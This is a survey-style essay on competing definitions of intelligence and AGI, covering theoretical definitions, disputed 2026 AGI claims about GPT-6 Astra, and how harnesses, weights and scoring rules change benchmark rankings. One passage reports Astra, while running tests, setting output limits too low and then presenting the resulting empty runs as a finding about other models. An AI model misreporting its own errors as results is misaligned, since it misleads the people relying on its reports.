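In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo used Carnap's criteria to compare six existing definitions. He preferred the one that equates intelligence with the ability to predict, but thought it failed to explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour. He therefore defined intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions.

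This definition is simple and does well on similarity, since people who foresee problems and avoid them usually seem intelligent. It is less exact. Chen warns against words such as "memory" that change their meaning between humans and machines, but "benefit" has the same problem. A farmer who expects rain benefits by bringing in the hay. A weather program may predict the rain more accurately, but it is unclear what would benefit the program, unless its users' gains count. Whether the farmer or the program is more intelligent also depends on the relative weight one gives to benefit and accuracy.

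Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, offers a formula instead:

intelligence density = log *N* / *C*

*N* is the number of independent outputs a system can produce in response to different inputs, and *C* is the length, in bits, of the system's full description. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help describe the other more briefly.

A multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so *C* is about 700. The base-2 logarithm of 100 is about 6.6, which gives a density of about 0.01. A larger table has an even lower density, because its length grows much faster than the logarithm. If a program needs 1,000 bits to describe a general method of multiplication, its density is about 0.07 for pairs of ten-digit numbers, which allow 10²⁰ possible questions. For thousand-digit numbers the density is about 6.6, and it keeps growing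 with longer numbers because the program stays the same length. Choi says that such a system "knows" multiplication, whereas the table only memorises it.

The formula reflects a common intuition about rote learning. Legg and Hutter accepted that a huge table of answers could be highly intelligent, but Choi gives such a table a density close to zero. A circuit that adds numbers falls in between. It needs more components to add longer numbers, so its density stays roughly constant, and Choi concludes that the circuit computes without knowing.

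Choi's own example does not quite fit his seemingly exact definition. He counts 100 independent outputs for the multiplication table, although 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 have the same answer. A bigger problem is that the definition does not always match the ordinary meaning of intelligence. A short program that repeats whatever someone types produces correct outputs for an unlimited range of inputs, so by Choi's criterion it knows how to copy, but few people would call it intelligent. The score can also mislead. If a 1,000-bit program and a trillion-bit neural network multiply equally well, the program's density is a billion times higher, even if the network can also translate poetry. Choi replies in effect that intelligence is always relative to a domain and that what matters is whether the density keeps growing, which could be true of both. His definition is therefore better at separating general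 methods from stored answers than at ranking systems that both have general methods.

In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) reject the focus on outputs altogether. They hold that intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. They describe the process by seven features:

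1. making and revising many attempts
2. returning to the same material over time
3. tolerating uncertainty instead of settling on an answer too early
4. responding to the material, such as a canvas or a dataset
5. judging which problems are worth solving
6. answering to other people's criticism
7. changing as a practitioner through the work

Two systems are weakly equivalent if their outputs match. They are strongly equivalent only if their processes share the seven features. The systems do not have to use the same algorithm, so a brain and a computer could be strongly equivalent.

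The language model Centaur shows why the difference matters. Its developers trained it on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments, and it predicts human choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still matches people's choices when researchers remove the instructions or make them misleading. This suggests that it does not use the meaning of the instructions, something its usual outputs alone would not reveal.

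The process criterion is the most complicated of the three, and some of its features, such as judging which problems are worthwhile, are hard to define exactly. Richardson and colleagues propose "process audits" that would rate people and machines on the same tasks, which could make the criterion fruitful. They also cite evidence that students with unrestricted access to a generative tool do better while using it, but do worse without it than classmates who never had it. This supports the claim that people need the process to acquire ability, but it does not show that intelligence consists of the process. People often consider someone who sees the answer at once more intelligent than someone who needs twenty drafts. Strong equivalence also measures how alike two systems are, so it cannot by itself establish which is more intelligent.

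### Why the disagreement persists

One explanation is that researchers study different things under the same name. Wang distinguishes five aims in AI: copying the structure of the brain, imitating human behaviour, solving hard problems, reproducing separate functions such as learning and planning, and finding general principles of rational action. He compares them to views of a mountain from different sides, which cannot be added together. A design that serves one aim may not serve another. Carnap had found a similar problem in the dispute over probability, where some people meant how strongly evidence supports a claim, others meant how often an event happens in the long run, and no broader concept covered both.

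This explanation fits the field's definitions well, but the survey evidence partly contradicts it. If neuroscientists and language researchers meant different things by intelligence, they should have chosen different criteria, but Højer and colleagues found no significant difference in their choices. The survey's list of criteria may have been too coarse to detect one, since a neuroscientist and a programmer can both tick "knowledge acquisition" while thinking of very different processes.

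Research communities also use definitions to distinguish their field from others, as Duch described for computational intelligence. Højer's survey suggests that researchers' views of intelligence are still related to their professional aims. The 16 per cent of respondents who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely than the others to call language models intelligent. About 86 per cent of computational linguists disagreed that the models were intelligent. These correlations do not show whether people adopt a view of intelligence to suit their work or choose work that suits their view.

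A third difficulty is that humans are the standard example of intelligence. A definition based too closely on humans excludes animals, machines and possible extraterrestrials, but one that is too broad includes ordinary calculators, and Wang thinks AI then becomes another name for computer science. Carnap's criterion of similarity does not settle how broad the definition should be, because people learned the word "intelligence" from human examples and disagree about how to extend it.

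What counts as AI may also change whenever machines succeed, much as a problem stops counting as computational intelligence under Duch's definition once someone finds an effective algorithm for it. McCarthy complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", although Krafft and colleagues found that this is not generally true of AI researchers. Of the 98 in their other survey, 93 per cent at least somewhat agreed that Apple's assistant Siri was AI technology, and 80 per cent said the same of automated number-plate readers, although both had been in use for years. Researchers can also come to credit machines with more ability. They split evenly in a 2022 survey on whether language models that learn only from text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, but only 36 per cent of Højer's respondents listed understanding as lacking. The questions and samples differed, so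 the size of the change is uncertain.

### Whether researchers need to agree

Many researchers do not consider the lack of a definition a problem. Sciences often define their central concepts well only after much of the work is done, and the boundaries of physics and biology developed gradually. Carnap's criteria partly support this view, because nobody can tell how fruitful a definition is until people have used it for a while. Stone goes further and argues for a "big tent" that includes several definitions and research that follows none of them. He warns that a narrow definition can be used to exclude good work. One of Højer's respondents doubted that intelligence is a useful concept for assessing either animals or machines, since their abilities can be studied separately.

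Wang agrees that research cannot wait for a consensus and does not expect one soon. But he argues that researchers cannot avoid using a working definition, because their goals and tests imply one even if they never state it. Members of the same project who assume different definitions may make design decisions that no technical fix can reconcile. Groups with different definitions also have no common basis for choosing benchmarks or judging progress. He therefore asks researchers to state their definitions and recognise that some are incompatible.

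Stone and Wang disagree less than this exchange suggests, since Stone also finds working definitions useful for focusing research. Stone is persuasive about the field as a whole, which has produced useful systems without agreeing on a definition. Wang's argument is stronger for comparisons, because nobody can show that a number-plate reader is more or less intelligent than a chess program without saying what "intelligent" means.

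The European Union's AI Act of 2024 avoids the problem by defining an "AI system" without defining intelligence. Its main requirements are that a machine-based system operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. The wording resembles a definition by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Krafft and colleagues had recommended that definition because it covers technology already in use. The Act does not require a system to adapt after deployment, so a neural network that reads number plates with fixed weights can be an AI system in law, although it has no intelligence by Wang's definition.

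## Artificial general intelligence as a disputed threshold, 2018 to 2026

OpenAI and several of its competitors have made artificial general intelligence (AGI) their goal. The term usually means a machine at least as capable as people over a wide range of tasks. In September 2026 the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived or was arriving. Others who study AI disagreed, partly because they meant something else by the term.

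Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces the popularity of the term "AGI" to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when some researchers thought their field had become too narrow and wanted to return to its original aim of building broadly capable machines. Deep Blue, for example, could beat Kasparov at chess but do nothing else. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else was wasting their time.

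The range of tasks has since shrunk. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics". A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, common definitions dropped physical tasks when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

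### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To check whether a system meets this definition, someone would have to list the kinds of work people do, decide how much each is worth, and compare the system with human workers. The charter doesn't specify how to do any of this.

Whether a machine counts as AGI can depend on how jobs are weighted. Imagine an economy with 60 carers earning $20,000 a year and 40 programmers earning $100,000. A machine that outperforms only the programmers is better at 40 per cent of the jobs, but those jobs account for 77 per cent of the wages. It is therefore AGI if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by number of jobs. If competition from the machine then cuts programmers' pay to $20,000, their share of wages also falls to 40 per cent, and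 the machine no longer qualifies by either measure, even though its abilities have not changed.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the charter's definition contains a value judgement. What counts as economically valuable depends on labour markets, regulation and what societies choose to reward, and she asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. One answer is that the charter's threshold is useful for predicting when AI will change the economy, whether or not it has much to do with intelligence.

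OpenAI's benchmark for this kind of work, GDPval, compares a model's output with that of professionals in 44 occupations. It covers only work that people do on computers, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could do the carers' work. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, the model at the centre of the September dispute.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, tied AGI to money even more directly. It reportedly counted a system as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profits. Microsoft's access to new OpenAI technology was to end once OpenAI reached AGI, so a demanding definition protected Microsoft. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Confirmation by the panel would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, but Microsoft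 would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 either way. By September 2026, the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* thought the definition was finally out of the agreement.

Profit is easy to check because accountants already measure it, but it is a poor sign of general intelligence. Google's parent company made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, while a machine that could do every job would make no profit if its owner gave it away.

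### Levels of breadth and performance

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scheme in 2023. They rate a system on two scales, one for how many kinds of task it can do (narrow or general) and one for how well it does them. The second scale has six levels:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| No AI | None |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
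| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than about 90 per cent of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than about 99 per cent of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

The scheme separates two meanings of "more intelligent", performing better and handling a wider range of tasks. Morris and colleagues rated Deep Blue as a "virtuoso" narrow system and ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", which is general but at a low level of performance. They judge only what a system can do, not how it does it, and leave physical tasks out of the main definition.

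Scientific American points out that the scheme doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system must master to count as general, or how to establish the human level for comparison. The first two gaps alone can change a system's rating by two levels. For example, a system might beat 90 per cent of skilled adults at six tasks out of ten but do only slightly better than unskilled people at the other four. It would be rated expert if six tasks were enough, but emerging if eight were required. Morris called the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

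Others have reused the vocabulary with different meanings. In 2026, the consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* said that Astra met a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier. "Competent AGI" is the first of four stages in Forrester's scheme, but it comes after "emerging AGI" in DeepMind's. Two people who call the same model "competent" may therefore be applying different standards.

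### A test battery from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychology, which grew out of Cattell's division between fluid and crystallized intelligence. Most of the major IQ tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow this theory.

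The framework has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests for each ability and applied them to two OpenAI models, released in 2023 and 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
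| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These profiles are good evidence that a theory of how humans differ doesn't apply unchanged to machines. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, but GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero in storing memories. *A Definition of AGI* calls such a profile "jagged".

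The profile of scores is more informative than the total. A model with full marks in nine abilities and none in storing memories would score 90 per cent, but might have to relearn a new colleague's name every morning. A company that wants an assistant for a year-long project would care more about that zero than about the other nine scores. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, but the theory does not require them.

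People also disagree about what counts as having an ability. Language models can make up for poor long-term memory by keeping a lot of text in view at once or by writing notes for later. Hendrycks and colleagues regard the first method as a workaround that can hide a missing ability. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the opposite view in the Stratechery interview. He considers it a detail whether a system changes its internal weights or writes its memories on a "scratchpad", as long as it can learn from its user and adapt. This repeats the disagreement over whether to look for intelligence in a system's mechanism or its results.

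### A list of ten tasks

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* uses particular tasks instead of abilities and weights. It records a bet made at the end of 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic about language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI systems can perform eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he is at least 91 per cent sure of winning.

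The tasks include following the plot of a new film and answering questions about its characters, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing legal briefs without inventing cases. They also include writing more than 10,000 lines of reliable code from a description in ordinary language, and translating proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. Three require work that could win a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar for a screenplay, or a Nobel Prize.

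A list like this is easier to apply than a phrase such as "most economically valuable work", and a panel of judges will settle doubtful cases. But it sets the threshold very high. Someone who can do none of the three prize-worthy tasks can complete at most seven, which is too few to pass, so almost everyone would fail. The list mixes prize-worthy tasks with others because the bet drew on two earlier lists by Marcus, one of which concerned intelligence on a par with leading humans. If AI failed the test, that would show that it cannot yet match the best human work in several fields, but it could still match a well-educated adult in all of them.

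### The statements about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended the briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," but he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Brockman was less definite in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, with Astra or with the next one. On this view, AGI arrives when enough people believe it has, but Turing had rejected this kind of opinion poll as absurd.

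Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, credited Astra without qualification with achieving AGI, in a post on X (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). NVIDIA supplied the chips for Astra's training and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was Huang's second such announcement that year. In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman had given him an unusual criterion, which was whether AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. If AGI existed in March, a model released in September cannot have been the first to reach it. The two statements are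 consistent only if Huang was using a different threshold the second time, and he didn't specify one.

The AGI Society examined both statements in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and found that neither specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web reports, however, that Brockman used one of OpenAI's phrases, "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, the phrase does not specify how to check the claim. Johnson asked which humans it refers to, what the machine is smarter at, and which tools and memory it may use.

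OpenAI was more cautious than its president. Its launch posts listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while also suggesting it was "sort of" here, or at least close.

### Astra against the proposed tests

Since neither man had named a test, the AGI Society compared Astra with many tests that researchers had proposed. It began by stating that no test for AGI is generally accepted. The table combines some of its findings with results and gaps that other sources report.

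| Test | What it examines | Evidence for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Working out unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness (the software around the model) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6 per cent |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6 per cent |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a command line | 57.9 per cent |
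| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2 per cent |
| Turing's imitation game | Conversation like a human's | Only evidence from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test | Creating something the system's designers cannot explain by its design | Only evidence from earlier GPT models |
| GDPval | Professional work | OpenAI reported no result |
| Marcus and Brundage's list | Eight of ten tasks | No result on launch day |

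Astra came close to the maximum in mathematics and, with one of the two harnesses, in the unfamiliar games. It is harder to decide whether it "met" the tests in the middle of the table. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld, which tests operating a computer, so it failed more than a quarter of the time, but OSWorld has no pass mark for general intelligence. Someone has to choose one, and the four kinds of definition would lead to different marks.

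Turing's imitation game suggests a clear standard, but the society could cite results only from earlier GPT models. A stronger model would probably do as well, although an interrogator looks for a particular machine's mistakes, and a new model may make different ones. Some other proposals the society lists, such as the coffee test, require a robot, so no on-screen test can replace them.

Even the highest scores on ARC-AGI-3 are limited evidence of AGI. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition takes Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning and sets the threshold at human level. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation calls the results a major milestone but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals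 and the real world often has neither. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of what people mean by AGI.

Walsh also said he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Such a discovery would count heavily against Astra under ARC Prize's definition, which covers any human skill. It would hardly matter under OpenAI's charter, because a machine can fail at such things and still outperform people at most paid work.

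Marcus similarly objected to inferring too much from benchmarks. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that good results, even across many tasks, are not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, which also requires flexibility and reliability. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day the model was released, Marcus (2026) called it impressive and asked for someone to try it on the bet's ten tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. At least two now seem closer than that suggests. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small unfamiliar games, which resemble the video-game task, and OpenAI used Astra to put a major new proof into a form that a computer can check. The bet's versions of these tasks are broader, covering almost any game and arbitrary proofs.

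### The proof by another model

That proof is OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society therefore treats the result as evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than what Astra can do. OpenAI announced the proof within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, which made it tempting to count it as evidence for them.

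The distinction matters because "general" normally describes the range of a single system. A calculator, a chess program and a translation program would together be more general than any one of them if their achievements could be added up, even though none could do another's work. Finding a proof and formalising it are also different skills. A mathematician who checks a colleague's proof line by line shows great competence, but might never have been able to discover it.

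Some definitions of AGI could be met by several systems together. OpenAI's charter and the wording of Marcus and Brundage's bet both refer to "systems" in the plural. A company might satisfy the charter with models that each did one kind of work better than people, even if no single model could do most kinds. Hendrycks's and DeepMind's definitions exclude this because they rate one system at a time. Under the charter, one could argue that the internal model's proof counts towards OpenAI having reached AGI, but it still wouldn't support Huang's announcement that Astra is AGI.

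### Whether the concept was ever clear

Some critics think the September dispute could not be settled because AGI was never a coherent idea. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems require different abilities, which can conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly because their minds are changing so fast, which also makes them poor at long-term planning. Johnson likewise does not believe Astra is AGI, because there is no stable definition or measurement by which to judge.

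Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, explained the present confusion differently in June 2026, saying that a target can be clear from far away and become vague only as one gets close. If so, the confusion is a result of progress and does not show that people were confused when they first set the goal.

The history of the definitions gives this argument some support. The chess program of 1975 is not AGI under any of the four kinds of definition, and a machine that independently did everything the best humans can do, including every kind of work, would be AGI under all of them. Before 2018 every existing machine was so far below the threshold that nobody needed to know exactly where it was. Brockman remembers expecting a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and says "it hasn't played out like that at all". The definitions began to give different results when models became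 excellent at some tasks but remained poor at others.

Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* shows how much informed people now disagree about AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived with the first large language models, because they could attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however badly. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human and learn better from much less reading. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, has used Astra and says it lacks a creative spark. They are judging the same models but give different weight to breadth, efficiency and originality.

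Gopnik's argument is strongest against the idea that general intelligence is a single quantity that a machine can have more or less of. It is weaker against a threshold such as the charter's or the ten tasks, because humans also have conflicting abilities and a machine only has to match humans at enough tasks. Irving's argument works only if the people who set the goal had roughly the same thing in mind, and agreement about extreme cases is weak evidence that they did.

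If Irving is right, a forecast of AGI made in 2018 was meaningful, but its accuracy can be judged only to within several years. Someone who predicted AGI for 2023 could cite Agüera y Arcas, and someone who predicted it for 2026 could cite Brockman. Marcus and Brundage's bet is an exception because they specified the tasks, how many had to be completed, and the deadline before they knew which models would exist.

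## How the definition decides which system comes out ahead, 2025 and 2026

People who accept the same test can still rank the same systems differently, because they may disagree about which software counts as part of a system or how to turn its results into one number. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, differ mainly because of the harness, the software around the model.

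### One model and two scores

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based and come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize first tried them on about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A player who needs fewer actions has learned the game from less experience, so counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the original ARC, which scored only the share of puzzles solved.

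A language model plays such a game through many separate requests, and the harness determines what information carries over from one request to the next. The Standard harness carries over only the notes Astra writes. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

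| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known figures come from different rows. At the same level of effort, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 points at "high". Memory mattered much more than effort, since Astra's worst result with the Provider Adapter is far above its best result without it. Higher spending does not explain the higher scores, since at "high" the run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000 and the Standard run about $41,000.

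ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The case for the Provider Adapter is that it shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. It also better matches the conditions for the human players, who did not have to write down everything they wanted to remember between moves.

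The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the use of the higher score to support a claim of AGI. The title is only half right. A model cannot play without a harness, the software that shows it the game and passes on its moves, so both the higher and lower scores depend on the harness as well as the model.

The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of whether any existing machine can learn these games, while the Standard score is a better basis for ranking models from different companies. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9 per cent score and calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". "Most intelligent" is a claim about rank, so the score can support it only if rival models are also tested with their own makers' memory features. A rival that scored 80 per cent under those conditions would be behind Astra's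 99.9 per cent but ahead of its 62.7 per cent.

Tools raise the same problem. In another harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built a small set of programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. This is fair to the humans, but Astra wrote the programs itself during the test, and a person who drew a map of the maze would probably get credit for the idea.

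Measured by experience, Astra now does better than the typical person who finished a level. With the Provider Adapter at "max", it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Costs are harder to compare because the human cost can mean either wages or energy. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game they attempted, about 19,000 times as much as the roughly 0.067 cents of electricity it would take to run a brain for that long.

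### Benchmarks and paid work

Even with a fixed harness, a ranking depends on which tasks stand for the ability in question. The research group Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index relies on a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

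*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. If capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. Epoch estimates all three together from the scores, then fixes the scale by setting an older Claude model at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The same lead in points between two models can correspond to different gaps in their benchmark scores. If a benchmark's difficulty lies halfway between the two models, a two-point lead corresponds to a gap of about 4 percentage points when the benchmark's slope is 0.08, but about 10 percentage points when it is 0.21. The formula also treats capability as a single quantity, so it cannot show that one model is better at mathematics and another at programming.

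Epoch also tests models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch sets for human work. On the index at that time, Astra scored 169 and Fable 166.

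The pattern was different a month later, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the successors of both models. The successors were roughly level at the top of the index, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead.

Such differences arise partly because benchmark designers prefer tasks whose answers are easy to check. In the October round, models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that only checks whether code runs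 would not catch this mistake.

Epoch's tasks are closer to paid work, but they represent the work of only one research organisation, which has its own house style. There are also only 11 tasks, so a model that raised its score on one of them from 30 to 100 per cent would raise its average by more than 6 points. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it keeps the test difficult, but the remaining tasks understate how much of Epoch's work a model can do.

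Other paid tasks can produce a different winner. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in the same month, although they considered it bad at software engineering. Their benchmark has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. They left out industries such as government and real estate because they wanted to cover the fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most. An employer asking which model is "better at real work" therefore has to specify the kind of work.

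### Partial credit or a finished job

Epoch gives partial credit, but the Remote Labor Index (RLI) does not. The RLI consists of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The score is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

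Giving partial credit and counting only finished tasks can rank the same systems in opposite orders. Suppose one system meets 65 per cent of the requirements on each of ten tasks. Another completes four tasks perfectly but meets only 30 per cent of the requirements on the other six. With partial credit, the first system wins with an average of 65 per cent to 58. If only finished tasks count, the second wins by four tasks to none. An editor who corrects every draft might prefer the first system, while a customer who wants to hand over whole jobs would prefer the second.

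This also applies to Epoch's November results. Hong found that none of the six models reached the standard for employees on any task. If Epoch had counted only tasks that met the standard, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would both have scored zero, and the 17-point difference between them would have disappeared.

RLI scores have nevertheless risen quickly. The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects when the benchmark appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety later reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. It had also given these models better harnesses, so the increase is not due to the models alone. In November 2026 Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

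Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had also tied on Epoch's index in October, so benchmark results sometimes match results on paid work. The OpenAI figure is for GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show how the newer GPT-6.2 Astra compares with Fable 5.2 on freelance projects.

### What changing the weights does

Whoever builds a composite index must decide how much each test counts. The best-known example is the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Version 5.0.1 groups nine evaluations into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis calls the index "a helpful synthesis of overall language model intelligence", so in effect it defines intelligence as an equal mix of these four categories, tested mostly in English text.

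A lead can disappear when a new version changes the tests. The software company Vellum cited version 4.1.1, on which Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and GPT-6 Astra 61.2, as evidence against OpenAI's claim to have the most intelligent model. Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026) pointed out that this version was already out of date and both models scored 53 on the current one.

Restricting an index to one subject, which gives every other subject a weight of zero, can reverse the order altogether. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared three versions of Epoch's index soon after Astra's release:

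| Benchmarks included | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering only | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. The full index gave Astra a two-point lead, but a programmer had reason to prefer Fable 5.1. These results fit an older pattern described in Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), which found that most generations of Claude models had done better in software than their overall index suggested.

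Small changes in the weights can also affect which system comes out ahead. In his online gallery of language models, Raschka (2026) estimates that Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category. He warns that such estimates can differ slightly from the official total, but they work well as an illustration. The table compares Mistral Large 4 with an imaginary rival that scores 28 in every category.

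| Weights for knowledge work, coding, science and general | Mistral Large 4 | Imaginary rival |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 and 25 per cent | 26.1 | 28 |
| 33, 25, 17 and 25 per cent | 28.3 | 28 |
| 10, 40, 40 and 10 per cent | 20.0 | 28 |

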